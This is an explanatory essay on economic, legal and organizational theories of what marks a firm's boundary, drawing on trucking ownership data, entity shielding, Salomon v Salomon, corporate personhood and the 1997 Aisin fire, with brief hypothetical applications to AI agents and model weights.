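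Around 1990, trucking companies began to install on-board computers that recorded speed, braking and fuel use. Companies could then check how well drivers drove and pay them accordingly. This removed an important advantage of letting drivers own their trucks but didn't affect the quarrels over return loads, so driver ownership should have fallen where the computers spread.

Baker and Hubbard used two government surveys, one covering 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987 and the other 35,204 in 1992. Drivers owned 14.6 percent of the trucks in 1987 and 10.1 percent in 1992. The surveys didn't follow individual trucks, so Baker and Hubbard sorted them into narrow segments, such as refrigerated food hauled long distances from California, and compared each segment with itself five years later. Segments that adopted more computers shifted further toward company drivers, especially on long hauls, where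 a driver has the most chance to speed and rest. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall in driver ownership to the computers.

Some of the details also fit. Drivers owned more of the trucks that pulled livestock and logging trailers, which usually go home empty and so leave no return load to argue about. Among those trucks, computers didn't bring a shift toward company drivers. On long hauls, company trucks with the simpler kind of computer got 0.29 more miles per gallon than those without, while the difference for owner-drivers was 0.13. This is what one would expect if the computers were improving the driving of people who had been careless with someone else's truck.

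Companies chose which trucks to equip, so something else could have changed both computer use and ownership. Baker and Hubbard partly dealt with this by using differences in adoption between types of cargo, since a company hauling chemicals has reasons unrelated to truck ownership for wanting a computer. The main estimates come from only 426 of the 3,676 segments, those with both owner-drivers and company drivers in both years. A simpler analysis of all the segments found an effect too small to distinguish from zero. This may be because nearly half of them had no owner-drivers in either year, so their share of owner-drivers could not fall.

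The study is good evidence that what people can put into a contract affects who owns what. It is weaker evidence for the bargaining in Grossman and Hart's model, because an owner-driver takes care of his truck mainly to preserve its value, not to have a better fallback in a negotiation. The arguments over return loads are closer to the model. Computers also don't always change ownership in the same direction. In a companion study, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard found that monitoring features led shippers to use their own trucks more, while features that help coordinate loads led them to hire outside carriers.

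### Whether contracts have to be incomplete

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, questioned the foundation of this approach. In the croissant example, A invests because she expects 70. She can apparently forecast what each outcome will be worth to her, yet she supposedly can't write a contract about the future because she can't describe it. Maskin and Tirole argue that people with her foresight can sign a contract about the payoffs alone and fill in the physical details once they know them. The contract also has to set up a procedure, in effect a game, in which both sides do best by reporting those details honestly.

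They proved that under fairly general conditions such a contract achieves everything a fully detailed one could, if the parties can commit not to renegotiate. In the models economists usually study, the result holds even if they can renegotiate, as long as they dislike risk at least slightly. If this is right, the gaps in contracts can't by themselves explain why ownership matters.

Hart and Moore replied the same year in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), with a model meant to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. Maskin and Tirole count it among several papers in which, for particular settings, the best complete contract is no contract at all. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, added that a theory of complete contracts may also be able to explain ownership. A textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku notes that nobody has seen Maskin and Tirole's procedures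 used in the actual economy. It also describes Hart's later approach, which drops the assumption of perfect rationality and allows that a seller who feels cheated by the agreed price may deliberately deliver shoddy goods.

Maskin and Tirole accept that the costs of writing contracts matter in reality. Their criticism is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive the firm from the behavior of perfectly rational people. It matters less to someone who only needs to know who decides when a contract doesn't cover a situation, since real contracts, such as those between dispatchers and drivers, have gaps.

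### Why companies own so much

Bengt Holmström's *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1999) argues that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The owner in the model is a person who works with the machine or needs its product. In a large company, the shareholders are the owners and the board makes the decisions, and few of them have ever used the machines. Twenty-five years after the 1986 paper, Holmström concluded in *Grossman-Hart (1986) as a Theory of Markets* that it explains markets better than firms. It shows that independent owners work hard because they can refuse a deal and go elsewhere.

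Hart and Moore's result about the hull and the galley is one explanation for why companies, rather than their workers, own nearly all the equipment. Holmström offers another, which is that whoever holds all the assets has the most power to decide how the organization works. Management can switch the ovens from bread to croissants without first buying them from six bakers. The bakers have some protection because they own their skills and can leave.

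Hart and Holmström later tried to close the gap in *A Theory of Firm Scope*, which concedes that the asset view fits owner-managed firms better than large companies. In their model, managers and workers get satisfaction from their work that can't be transferred to others as money can. Separate firms ignore the effects of their decisions on each other, while a merged firm considers those effects but gives too little weight to its managers' and workers' satisfaction. The asset view therefore fits the bakery, which one woman owns and presumably runs, more easily than it fits a listed company with a hundred subsidiaries.

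### Firms made of people, data and model weights

In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales objected that ownership isn't the only source of power in a firm. They argued that a firm can often do better by controlling who gets access to a critical resource, such as a machine, an idea or an important client. Owning a machine gives someone bargaining power whether or not she has learned to run it. A worker with access but no ownership gains power only by becoming good at using the machine, so access more reliably rewards learning that skill.

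Their best-known case is the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi, described in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (2001). Investors tried to discipline the chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left and took many key executives and some important clients with him. The shareholders still owned the same assets but had lost a sizeable part of the business. Rajan and Zingales conclude that the economic organization, which includes people tied to a critical resource, may have a very different boundary from the legal entity. They also think such departures have become easier, because a group of managers who can raise money from outside investors can buy equipment like their old employer's.

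A defender of the asset view could accept all of this. Hart and Moore would predict that Saatchi could leave, because the agency owned little that his colleagues and clients needed. But then the firm in their sense was perhaps some offices and a brand name, and it never included most of what the investors thought they had bought.

The view fits data better than it fits people, because an owner can keep others from using data. The insurance company's client list is an example, and Rajan and Zingales suggest that consulting firms have grown partly because each has a shared database of past work that it can own. However, a thief can copy a database and leave the original in place, which is not possible with a bakery's oven. The owner still has every record but has lost the ability to exclude others, which is all that ownership consists of on Hart and Moore's definition.

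The same reasoning extends to model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and determine how it behaves. A company that keeps its weights secret can decide who uses them, so they are inside the firm. If it publishes them for anyone to download, it gives up most of that control, and they are hardly inside any firm. Weights also turn some skills into property. A rota manager who resigns takes her skill with her, but a model that has learned to plan rotas stays with whoever holds the weights. If a bakery rents such a model over the internet, the supplier holds the weights and decides everything the subscription terms leave open. Another firm then partly controls the bakery's rota, much as drivers who own their vans control its deliveries.

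### Taking an oven and hiring a baker

If a firm consists of the assets one owner controls, an intruder is anyone who takes over decisions about those assets without the owner's permission. An AI agent that used a stolen password to change the temperature of the bakery's ovens would cross the boundary, even if the bread came out better. The bakery doesn't own its head baker's skill, so an agent that persuaded her to leave for twice the wages would not cross the boundary unless it also got her to bring trade secrets. An AI could therefore destroy a firm that depends on its staff, by persuading them all to leave, without intruding on it in this sense.

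Some interference with assets is harder to classify. Someone who cuts off the whole street's electricity stops the ovens but gains no control over them, and the owner can still decide who may use them. Critch's measure of infiltration can detect this, but a rule that protects only the owner's right to exclude others would not cover it.

Whether the café's purchasing agent may pay the drivers to change the order of their rounds depends on who owns the vans. The drivers own them, so the agent may make the offer. If the bakery owned them, the offer would be an attempt to redirect the bakery's property without asking the bakery.

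## The view that a company is a pool of assets set apart by law

The baking company owns the bakery's ovens, and the woman who owns all its shares does not. Grossman and Hart could ignore this difference because she decides how to use the ovens either way, but it matters to her creditors. If she defaults on a personal loan, the lender can go after her house, her car and her shares, but it can't take an oven from the bakery.

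This protection is called entity shielding. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argued that it is the one essential contribution of organizational law, the law of companies, partnerships, trusts and similar bodies. They accepted Jensen and Meckling's description of the firm as a nexus of contracts and took it literally, treating the firm as the party that signs all the contracts. A firm needs a pool of assets that creditors can seize if it breaks its promises, because nobody will sign with a party that has nothing to forfeit. A human trader has such a pool too, but a company's pool is separate from the property of its owners and managers, and the company's own creditors have first claim on it.

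They use "creditors" to mean everyone the firm still owes something under a contract, including a couple who have paid for a wedding cake. They thought limited liability, though more famous, was much less important than entity shielding. The two rules together make up asset partitioning.

### Two lenders and one failure

Suppose the bakery's owner also runs a boat-hire business. A flour mill has sold the bakery £80,000 of flour on credit, and a boatyard has lent the boat business £120,000. The bakery's assets are worth £100,000. A storm wrecks most of the boats, and the rest are worth £20,000. The owner has no other property.

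If she runs both businesses in her own name, they form one pool with £120,000 of assets and £200,000 of debts. Each creditor gets 60 pence in the pound. The mill loses £32,000 because of a storm at sea, although the bakery could have paid it in full.

With entity shielding but no limited liability, the mill has first claim on the bakery and is repaid in full. The boatyard takes the boats and, because the owner is still personally liable for the boatyard's loan, the £20,000 left in the bakery. If she also has limited liability, the boatyard gets only the boats, and she keeps the £20,000.

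| | Mill recovers | Boatyard recovers | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partitioning | £48,000 | £72,000 | £0 |
| Entity shielding only | £80,000 | £40,000 | £0 |
| Entity shielding and limited liability | £80,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |

Each row adds up to £120,000, so partitioning only changes who bears the loss. The benefit comes earlier, when the lenders set their terms. A miller can tell whether a bakery is doing well but probably knows nothing about boats. Hansmann and Kraakman use the example of a company that owns both hotels and oil fields. A linen supplier who deals with many hotels can easily judge the hotel business, and if that business is a separate company, the supplier needn't worry much about oil. Suppliers to both businesses should then offer better terms.

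The saving is larger when the businesses have less in common. It is presumably small for the bakery and its building, which are likely to do well or badly together, so limited liability remains the better reason to separate them.

Partitioning also has drawbacks. A small pool of assets is exhausted more easily than a large one, since profits from bread can no longer cover losses from boats. An owner who sees one company failing may also move its assets to the other. Courts can reverse some of these transfers, and occasionally they make owners pay the company's debts, which is called veil piercing.

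### Weak and strong shielding

Entity shielding is weak if it only puts the firm's creditors ahead of the owners' personal creditors, as in traditional partnerships. Business corporations have strong shielding, which adds liquidation protection, so neither an owner nor her personal creditors can force the firm to pay out her share.

The addition matters, for example, to a bakery that five partners own equally. The bakery has no debts and is worth £300,000 as a running business, but only £100,000 if its assets are sold separately. One partner defaults on a personal loan of £50,000. If her lender can force a sale, he gets her fifth of the proceeds, £20,000, and the other four partners together lose £160,000. He can therefore threaten to break up the bakery unless he is paid the full £50,000. This is another kind of hold-up, by someone who may never have dealt with the bakery before. Under strong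 shielding, he can only take over her shares, then wait for dividends or find a buyer.

Charities and some trusts have an even stronger version, in which the beneficiaries' creditors have no claim on the assets at all. If a homeless shelter's residents are in debt, for example, their creditors can't take the shelter's beds.

### Why contracts could hardly do this

A sole trader who wanted to give the mill first claim on her ovens by contract would need the consent of every present and future personal creditor, such as her mortgage bank, her credit card company and a dentist who bills her. Each agreement would have to distinguish business property from personal property, even though flour and cash come and go every day.

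Even if she could afford all this paperwork, the mill couldn't rely on her to do it. As she approaches bankruptcy, a new lender will offer her better terms if she leaves the clause out, and the mill is unlikely to find out in time. It can sue her for breaking her promise, but by then she has no money, and the lender never promised the mill anything. The problem is worse with several owners, because each bears the whole cost of the clause, in more expensive personal credit, but shares the benefit with the others.

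Hansmann and Kraakman also consider other legal tools. American law lets a business pledge assets it doesn't yet own, but the public filing has to name each secured creditor, so the bakery would need a new filing for almost every new supplier. If the owners instead transferred the ovens to a manager, their own creditors couldn't reach the ovens, but the manager's creditors could. Trust law solves this by keeping what a trustee holds for others away from the trustee's own creditors, which is why Hansmann and Kraakman count a trust as a legal entity. For liquidation protection, co-owners can promise one another not to divide their property, but the law limits how long such a promise can last, and the promise probably wouldn't bind their creditors.

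Organizational law in effect adds a term to every personal loan without the lender's consent. The term gives a company's creditors first claim on any property the borrower puts into the company. The borrower and lender can't agree to drop the term, because if they could, the mill would again have to check every loan.

### What limited liability is for

Limited liability is easier to arrange privately, because the firm needs consent only from people it is already dealing with. English businesses did this before Parliament made limited liability generally available in 1855. By 1844 England had nearly a thousand joint stock companies, which were legally much like partnerships but had transferable shares. Some had thousands of shareholders. Many companies put "Limited" after their names and wrote limits on liability into their contracts, and in 1852 a court upheld such a clause.

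Without limited liability, a rich shareholder has to worry about how poor the other shareholders are, because creditors will come to her for whatever the others can't pay. She will also want the company to take fewer risks than the others want. With limited liability, every shareholder gains or loses the same amount per share, which makes it easier to take decisions together and to trade shares. Lenders also have more reason to watch the managers when they can't claim the owners' personal assets. The main drawback is that owners may take excessive risks with the lenders' money, or take assets out of the company just before it fails.

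Weaker rules can provide some of the same benefits. From 1849 to 1931, California made each shareholder liable for a proportionate part of a corporation's unpaid debts, so someone with 5 percent of the shares owed 5 percent of the shortfall.

This argument concerns people who chose to deal with the company. A cyclist hit by a delivery van had no chance to ask who owned the van or to negotiate over the owner's liability. Hansmann and Kraakman think limited liability toward accident victims is probably inefficient and largely a historical accident, and they would replace it with a proportionate rule like California's. Their defense of limited liability therefore applies much better to the flour mill's £80,000 than to the cyclist's hospital bill.

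### Why shielding took so long

Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, studied entity shielding in ancient Rome, medieval Italy, early modern England and the United States. They found that it spread slowly, despite its usefulness, because it also makes cheating easier. A merchant can borrow against a warehouse, move it into a partnership and borrow against it again. Weak shielding also requires courts that can collect a bankrupt's assets and sort the creditors into groups. Strong shielding traps an owner's money in the firm, where whoever is in control may abuse the other owners.

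The ordinary Roman partnership had no shielding. Wealthy Romans did much of their business through slaves, who traded with a fund called a *peculium*. If the business failed, the master usually lost no more than the fund, but his personal creditors seem to have had the same claim on it as the business's creditors. This was limited liability without entity shielding, a combination that Hansmann and colleagues found in no other important type of business. They think it made sense because a single owner could easily have used shielding to hide property from his creditors. The large firms that built public works and collected taxes for the Roman state had tradable shares, and probably strong shielding too.

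Italian cities developed weak shielding for partnerships in the later Middle Ages, along with bankruptcy procedures and better bookkeeping. A merchant's creditors in one city had first claim on the assets he kept there, and a court could divide those up before he fled with the rest. Limiting the partners' liability was riskier. In 1310 Siena, then the leading banking city in Europe, made each partner liable for only his share of the debts. This made it so hard for Sienese banks to attract credit that Florence had permanently overtaken Siena by the time Siena repealed the law in 1342.

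Strong shielding appeared in the *commenda*, in which an investor on land financed a trader for one voyage. Neither the investor nor his creditors could withdraw his money while the ship was away. The trader couldn't easily run off with the goods, because they were in the hold or in a foreign port and he had to bring home whatever he wanted to keep. Hansmann and colleagues describe the ship's hull as the firm's boundary, which was unusual in being both legal and physical.

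In England, the first creditor to sue a failing merchant used to take what he could. Parliament began to replace this with proportional sharing among creditors in 1542. In *Craven v. Knight* (1683), the Court of Chancery gave partnership creditors first claim on partnership assets, and in 1715 it gave personal creditors first claim on personal assets. A company usually needed a charter to get strong shielding, and Parliament granted only ten charters between 1630 and 1680. Businesses without one got much the same result by having trustees hold their assets. New York passed a general incorporation law in 1811, and Britain followed in 1844, eleven years before it added limited liability.

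Small firms largely remained partnerships until the twentieth century. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2005), in *The New Business Entities in Evolutionary Perspective*, explain that an owner who both controlled a small firm and had limited liability could too easily strip it of assets. Lenders started to accept owners having both control and limited liability once better accounts, credit ratings and bankruptcy law let them see what the firm owned.

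The history fits the theory well, though perhaps partly because Hansmann and colleagues use the theory to fill gaps in the records. There is little direct evidence that the Roman contractors or the early English and Dutch trading companies had strong shielding. Hansmann and colleagues infer it mainly from the companies' tradable shares, reasoning that shares are hard to trade without it. These cases therefore can't also confirm that tradable shares require strong shielding. *Craven v. Knight* and the Italian bankruptcy rules are better evidence because they dealt directly with who could seize which assets.

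### Owners who can't take the ovens back

Ricks (2017), in *Organizational Law as Commitment Device*, accepts that entity shielding matters but doubts that it is the only essential function of organizational law. Ricks argues that organizational law also lets co-owners give up their property rights in particular assets. Someone who holds a fifth of a bakery company's shares doesn't own a fifth of each oven, so she can't take an oven when she leaves. The owners can then build a business worth more than its parts without fearing that one of them, or an heir, will break it up.

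A contract among the owners would be weaker, because an owner's heirs would not have signed it and the usual remedy for breaking a contract is money. The owner who took the oven might have to pay damages, but the bakery would still be missing an oven.

The old common-law partnership largely fits this view, even though individual partners held formal title to its assets. Ricks studied the five leading nineteenth-century treatises on partnership and found that other doctrines took away most of the powers that title usually gives an owner. No partner could remove an asset on his own, and even when a partner's death formally dissolved the partnership, the courts tried to keep the assets together.

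Ricks also argues that entity shielding saves lenders less effort than Hansmann and Kraakman suppose. In corporate groups, a subsidiary often guarantees its parent's debts. If the baking company guaranteed the boat company's loan, the boatyard would have a claim on the ovens after all. The mill would have to check for such guarantees, which is similar to the checking that shielding was supposed to make unnecessary.

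Ricks seems to be right that organizational law has more than one essential function. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that, without organizational law, co-owners could permanently give up the right to withdraw their assets. That doubt is hard to reconcile with their claim that shielding is the law's only essential contribution. Shielding assets and preventing their withdrawal are also closely connected. A personal creditor can usually do only what the owner could have done, so if an owner can't remove an oven, her creditors usually can't either.

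But Ricks's account doesn't explain companies with one owner, such as the baking company. Its owner has no co-owners to make commitments to, and she can have it sell an oven whenever she likes. The company still matters to the mill, because it puts the mill ahead of her personal creditors. Entity shielding applies to more companies, though commitment probably matters more in firms with many owners. Either way, the law provides something contracts alone could hardly provide, which counts against the claim that a firm is only contracts.

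### Salomon's boot company

The leading English case on whether a company is separate from its owners concerned Aron Salomon, who had made boots in London for decades as a sole trader. In 1892 he sold the business to a new company, A. Salomon and Company, Limited. The law required seven shareholders, so Salomon, his wife, their daughter and four of their sons took one share each.

The price was about £39,000, which the judges later thought far too high. Salomon took £20,000 of it in shares, which gave him 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. He took another £10,000 in debentures, documents that recorded the company's debt to him and pledged its assets as security. Nearly all the rest paid off the old business's debts, and he kept about £1,000 in cash.

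The boot trade soon turned bad. To raise money, Salomon gave up his debentures so that the company could issue new ones to Edmund Broderip, who lent Salomon £5,000. Salomon passed this on to the company but kept an interest in whatever remained of the debentures after Broderip was repaid. The company failed in 1893. Its assets covered Broderip's loan and left about £1,000. Salomon claimed this remainder as a secured creditor, which would leave nothing for the unsecured creditors, to whom the company owed more than £7,000.

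The liquidator winding up the company argued that it was just Salomon under another name and that Salomon should pay its debts. The trial judge agreed because he saw the company as Salomon's agent. The Court of Appeal also ruled against Salomon, treating the company as his trustee and the relatives as dummy shareholders. Salomon then appealed to the House of Lords as a pauper.

The Lords unanimously ruled for Salomon in *Salomon v Salomon*, reported in 1897. The statute required seven shareholders, but it didn't require them to be independent or to hold a substantial stake. Once registered, the company was a different person from Salomon and owned the business. The Lords found no fraud, and the creditors had notice that they were dealing with a limited company. Salomon therefore did not owe the company's debts, and he could be one of its secured creditors like anybody else.

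This complicates the idea that the boundary protects a company's creditors. It kept the boot company's assets for its own creditors, but Salomon had made himself one of them and ranked ahead of the suppliers. Lord Macnaghten, one of the judges, called it a great scandal that debenture holders could generally take everything when a company failed. In 1900 Parliament required companies to enter many such charges on a public register. This gave suppliers a better chance of finding out who would be paid before them, but didn't change the boundary.

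### Personhood as a bundle

The Lords called the company a person. In law, a person is anyone or anything that can have rights and duties, and the law can assign these separately. A British company formed in 1844 could own property and sign contracts, but its shareholders didn't have limited liability. In the twentieth century, many American states allowed clubs to own property and go to court in their own names while leaving members liable for their debts. A legal person can also be something other than a human being or an organization. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two people to act on its behalf.

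In the United States, corporations gained some constitutional rights piecemeal. *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) arose after New Hampshire rewrote the college's royal charter to bring the college under public control. Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", but the Supreme Court ruled for the college because the charter was a contract and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. Justice Joseph Story pointed out that a state could, when granting a charter, reserve the power to amend it, and states began to do so routinely.

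By the end of the century the Court also treated corporations as persons with a right to equal protection of the laws. It was selective about which rights it extended to them. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), it held that corporations have some protection against unreasonable searches but no privilege against self-incrimination.

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), a nonprofit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries, but federal law barred corporations from using their general funds for such broadcasts shortly before an election. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. The majority held that the government can't restrict political speech merely because the speaker is a corporation, and described corporations as associations of citizens. The separate ban on corporate donations to candidates remained in force.

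In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the right came from a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which protects a "person's" exercise of religion. A family that owned a chain of craft stores objected on religious grounds to providing insurance that covered certain contraceptives. The Court held, again by five to four, that "person" included closely held companies. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that protecting the company protected the people who owned it. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that owners who incorporate separate themselves from the company and escape its debts, and asked why the separation should hold only when it suits them.

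Her objection is serious if a company has one boundary for every purpose, because the company could claim the family's religion while the family stayed protected from the company's debts. But if personhood is a bundle of separate rights and duties, the two results can coexist, and each needs its own justification. The rule about debts may be good for lending and still have no bearing on whether the company must cover contraceptives.

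The philosopher John Dewey had already made a more general version of this point in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926). Lawyers had argued for generations over whether a corporation was a fiction, a privilege granted by the state or a real being with a will of its own. Dewey argued that "person" in law "signifies what law makes it signify", and that people had used each theory to support opposite conclusions. Marshall's words, for example, accompanied an 1819 ruling that protected a corporation from a state. In 2010 Justice John Paul Stevens quoted them in dissent to argue that the government could restrict corporate speech.

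Dewey didn't think the choice of legal persons was arbitrary. Trees and molecules would behave the same whether or not the law gave them rights and duties, but people and corporations act differently when they have them. So there can be good reasons to make the baking company a legal person, such as getting its bills paid. Its legal personhood doesn't show whether it has a mind or interests of its own.

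### A boundary for creditors

On this view, a company's boundary is unusually sharp and public. The companies register shows that the baking company exists, and anyone who deals with it can see whose name is on the contract. The register doesn't list each oven, so someone may still have to check invoices and account books to decide which assets are inside the boundary. But nobody has to work out who controls the drivers or how much the bakery depends on them.

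The boundary exists because the law recognizes it, and the legislature that allows people to form companies can change the terms. Judges also helped shape the boundary in *Craven v. Knight*, and English businesses without charters put together a substitute from partnership and trust law. A company doesn't have to maintain itself the way Critch's living systems do. A registered company with £10 in the bank and no staff has the same kind of legal boundary as a busy bakery.

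The boundary mainly protects creditors, sometimes against the owner herself. Suppose the baking company can't pay the flour mill, and the owner tells an AI bookkeeping agent to pay her personal credit card bill from the company's account. On this view the agent should refuse. Her consent isn't enough, even though she owns every share, because the money is there for the company's creditors and the mill hasn't agreed.

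## The view that the firm is an organization that maintains its own boundary

A dormant company can keep its legal boundary for years, but the bakery would close within days if nobody ordered flour, answered the phone or repaired the ovens. Organization theorists call it an open system because it survives only by taking in flour, labor and money from its surroundings and sending out bread and wages. It also has to regulate this exchange, and on this view its boundary is whatever does so. The bakery would run out of flour if it let nothing in, but the bakers would never finish a batch if every customer could walk up to the ovens and change an order.

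The idea came late to the study of management. *Toward Permeable Boundaries of Organizations?* (Ringel, Hiller and Zietsma, 2018) recounts that early writers such as Frederick Taylor concentrated on designing the work inside an organization and largely ignored its surroundings. Researchers began to take the surroundings seriously in the 1960s.

### Protecting the core

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James D. Thompson tried to combine the two approaches. An organization depends on a world it can't predict, yet it needs predictable conditions to work efficiently. Thompson argued that organizations therefore try to seal off their technical core, the part that does the main work. In the bakery, that is the bakers and their ovens. He described four ways to protect it:

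- Buffering absorbs a disturbance before it reaches the core. The bakery keeps a week's flour in the storeroom, so a late delivery doesn't stop the ovens.
- Leveling reduces the disturbance at its source. The bakery charges more for cakes on Saturdays and less on Tuesdays, which spreads out the orders.
- Forecasting prepares the core for changes that the first two methods can't remove. The owner hires a second pastry cook before Easter.
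- Rationing is the last resort. When half the bakers have flu, the bakery fills the cafés' standing orders and turns other customers away.

Buffering and leveling are easy to confuse. *Organizational Buffering* (Lynn 2005) gives the example of a confectioner who worries about running short of cocoa butter. Keeping some in reserve is buffering, but buying cocoa futures to secure the supply is leveling.

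Thompson also proposed that organizations try to place their boundaries around activities that would be "crucial contingencies" if left outside (transcribed in Nickols 2019, *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*). If one missed delivery could lose the bakery its biggest café, for example, the bakery has a reason to employ its own drivers. Williamson would often predict the same thing, but on the grounds that an outside driver might exploit the bakery. Thompson's explanation applies even if the only risk is that the driver's van might break down.

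In *Reducing Uncertainty*, Kamps and Pólos (1999) rebuilt Thompson's argument in formal logic and concluded that it doesn't hold for organizations without a separate core, which include many small firms whose owners do the work themselves. If the bakery's owner answers the phone while kneading dough, nothing shields the baking from complaints. Kamps and Pólos suggest that this lack of protection may help explain why so many small firms fail. Their conclusion depends partly on defining buffering as something an organization does for one of its parts, which excludes the spare sack of flour kept by a woman who bakes alone.

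The evidence for Thompson's theory is thin. Lynn found only five direct tests of whether buffering reduces the effects of turbulence, and the three that followed Thompson's theory most closely had mixed results. One found that school systems were more buffered than oil producers, the opposite of what Thompson had predicted. Another found more buffering in larger organizations and in less certain environments, which fits his reasoning.

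Critics add that spare stock is expensive and makes people complacent, and that in many service businesses the customers are already in the core. The organization theorist Louis Pondy thought that advice to buffer rested on a misunderstanding, because an open system survives through the flow that keeps its parts organized.

### The people at the edge

People in boundary-spanning roles regulate the organization's boundary. Howard Aldrich and Diane Herker described these roles in 1977. *The Impact of Boundary Spanning on Organizational Learning* draws on their work for two functions of the roles, which are to gather and process information for the organization and to represent the organization to outsiders.

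The bakery's order clerk filters information when she turns forty phone calls into a list of loaves. She tells the bakers that a café wants twenty more croissants and leaves out the café manager's opinion of the new parking rules. The owner represents the bakery to outsiders when she asks the council for a loading bay. Filtering protects the bakers from overload, but it also makes them depend on the clerk's judgment. If she dismisses three complaints about a metallic taste as fussiness, they may never hear of the problem.

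Suppose the café's purchasing agent stops waiting for the clerk and messages the bakers directly, forty times a morning. It has taken no asset and broken no contract, and the mill's claim on the ovens is unaffected. On the open-systems view, it has still bypassed the boundary, because the clerk's job is to decide what reaches the bakers.

### Four boundaries around one bakery

Thompson's account assumes that people know roughly what belongs to the organization. In *Organizational Boundaries and Theories of Organization*, Santos and Eisenhardt (2005) argued that researchers had paid too much attention to the efficiency boundary, and distinguished three others. The efficiency boundary follows legal ownership and separates what a firm does itself from what it buys, as in Coase and Williamson. The power boundary includes everything the firm can influence. The competence boundary contains the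 firm's resources and the way it combines them. The identity boundary depends on its members' often unconscious sense of "who we are".

Four people connected with the bakery show how far these can diverge. A temporary baker started on Monday and hasn't learned the recipes. A contract driver has done the same round for twelve years, knows every café's back door and earns nearly all his income from the bakery. A farmer sells the bakery most of her eggs and will change the hens' feed if it asks. A retired head baker still says "we" when she talks about the bread.

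| | Efficiency | Power | Competence | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary baker | inside | inside | outside | outside |
| Contract driver | outside | inside | inside | inside |
| Egg farmer | outside | inside | outside | outside |
| Retired head baker | outside | outside | outside | inside |

Some of these entries are debatable, since influence and belonging come in degrees, but no two columns match. Santos and Eisenhardt say the four boundaries are related and develop together. For example, if the bakery put the driver on the payroll, it would move its efficiency boundary to where the other three already are. Being hired might also change how he feels about the bakery.

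### The Aisin fire

On February 1, 1997, a fire at a factory in Kariya, Japan, destroyed the lines that made proportioning valves, brake parts the size of a cigarette pack. The factory belonged to Aisin Seiki, a parts maker about 20 percent owned by Toyota, and made all of Aisin's proportioning valves, 32,500 a day. Nearly every Toyota vehicle needed one. Toyota's just-in-time production deliberately keeps inventories small, so only two or three days' worth were in stock.

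*Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) reconstructs what happened next. Aisin asked other companies to make the valves and began faxing them its drawings on Sunday. Sixty-two firms responded, including Toyota, 22 of Aisin's suppliers and 36 of Toyota's regular ones. About 150 more helped indirectly, for instance by finding machine tools. Most of the firms making the valves had never made one before. Aisin had saved so few of its special drills that it could give each firm only one, a clear case of rationing in Thompson's sense.

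Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier to Aisin with 320 employees, was the first firm to finish a prototype, on Monday. Kayaba, a maker of shock absorbers, passed the work to three small workshops, one made up of its president, two craftsmen and three part-timers. Denso, Toyota's largest supplier, sent some of its other work elsewhere to free about 40 machines. Its engineers also redrew Aisin's plans to suit ordinary machine tools, and Aisin passed the new version to the other firms.

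Toyota and its affiliates shut 20 of their 30 assembly lines on Monday and almost everything on Tuesday and Wednesday. Two plants reopened on Thursday and the rest on Friday. By the following Monday, February 10, they were making 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, close to the planned 15,500. Firms such as Denso and Kayaba started work without any agreement about payment. Aisin later reimbursed their expenses, and Toyota gave its direct suppliers a bonus equal to 1 percent of their sales to Toyota that quarter.

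Counts of the firms that helped Toyota recover vary. The news story *Toyota Manages Quick Recovery from Fire* credits 36 suppliers and more than 150 subcontractors with nearly 50 production lines. Nishiguchi and Beaudet give 62 firms in one place and about 70 in another. Any count has to stop somewhere, because suppliers have suppliers of their own.

Larger stocks of valves would have helped. The published version of the study, *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* (MIT Sloan Management Review), reports that Isuzu and Suzuki also used Aisin's valves but avoided the shutdown. Isuzu had five days' stock and Suzuki three or four, compared with Toyota's two or three. The two companies could also give priority to models that didn't need the part. Still, none of the firms interviewed was considering giving up just-in-time production. In 2016, an explosion at another brake factory in Kariya, owned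 by an Aisin subsidiary, led Toyota to suspend 14 production lines (S&P Global 2016).

### Which unit repaired itself?

Aisin is the obvious candidate, because it owned the factory. Its managers set up an emergency unit at 5:30 a.m. while the lines were still burning, and Aisin kept control of final assembly, inspection and delivery. But when car production returned to the planned level in mid-February, Aisin was making less than a tenth of the valves. It returned to making nearly all of them only at the end of March. In the first three weeks, at least 300 Toyota employees were working at Aisin at any time, along with about 250 people from Aisin's suppliers.

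The Toyota group fits better, though imperfectly. The helpers included Kayaba, in which Nissan held almost as many shares as Toyota, and Brother, which made sewing machines. Many other companies declined because they lacked the equipment. So a network with no legal boundary restored the supply of valves, and most of its members returned to their usual work within weeks.

The network's members also kept making their own decisions. Aisin proposed six design changes to Taiho Kogyo, another supplier, which rejected five because they didn't suit its machines. The most plausible answer is that repair happened at two levels. The network restored the flow of valves in about a week, and Aisin rebuilt its own production over two months with borrowed staff. Critch's definition allows for this, because a living system can contain smaller ones.

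The suppliers helped partly out of self-interest. Nishiguchi and Beaudet point out that a supplier that refused risked losing Toyota's business, and that most suppliers were losing millions of yen for each day the plants stayed shut. Their account relies on interviews with managers at six companies that took part, and companies that declined might have described the episode less favorably.

### What a Markov-blanket test would have to measure

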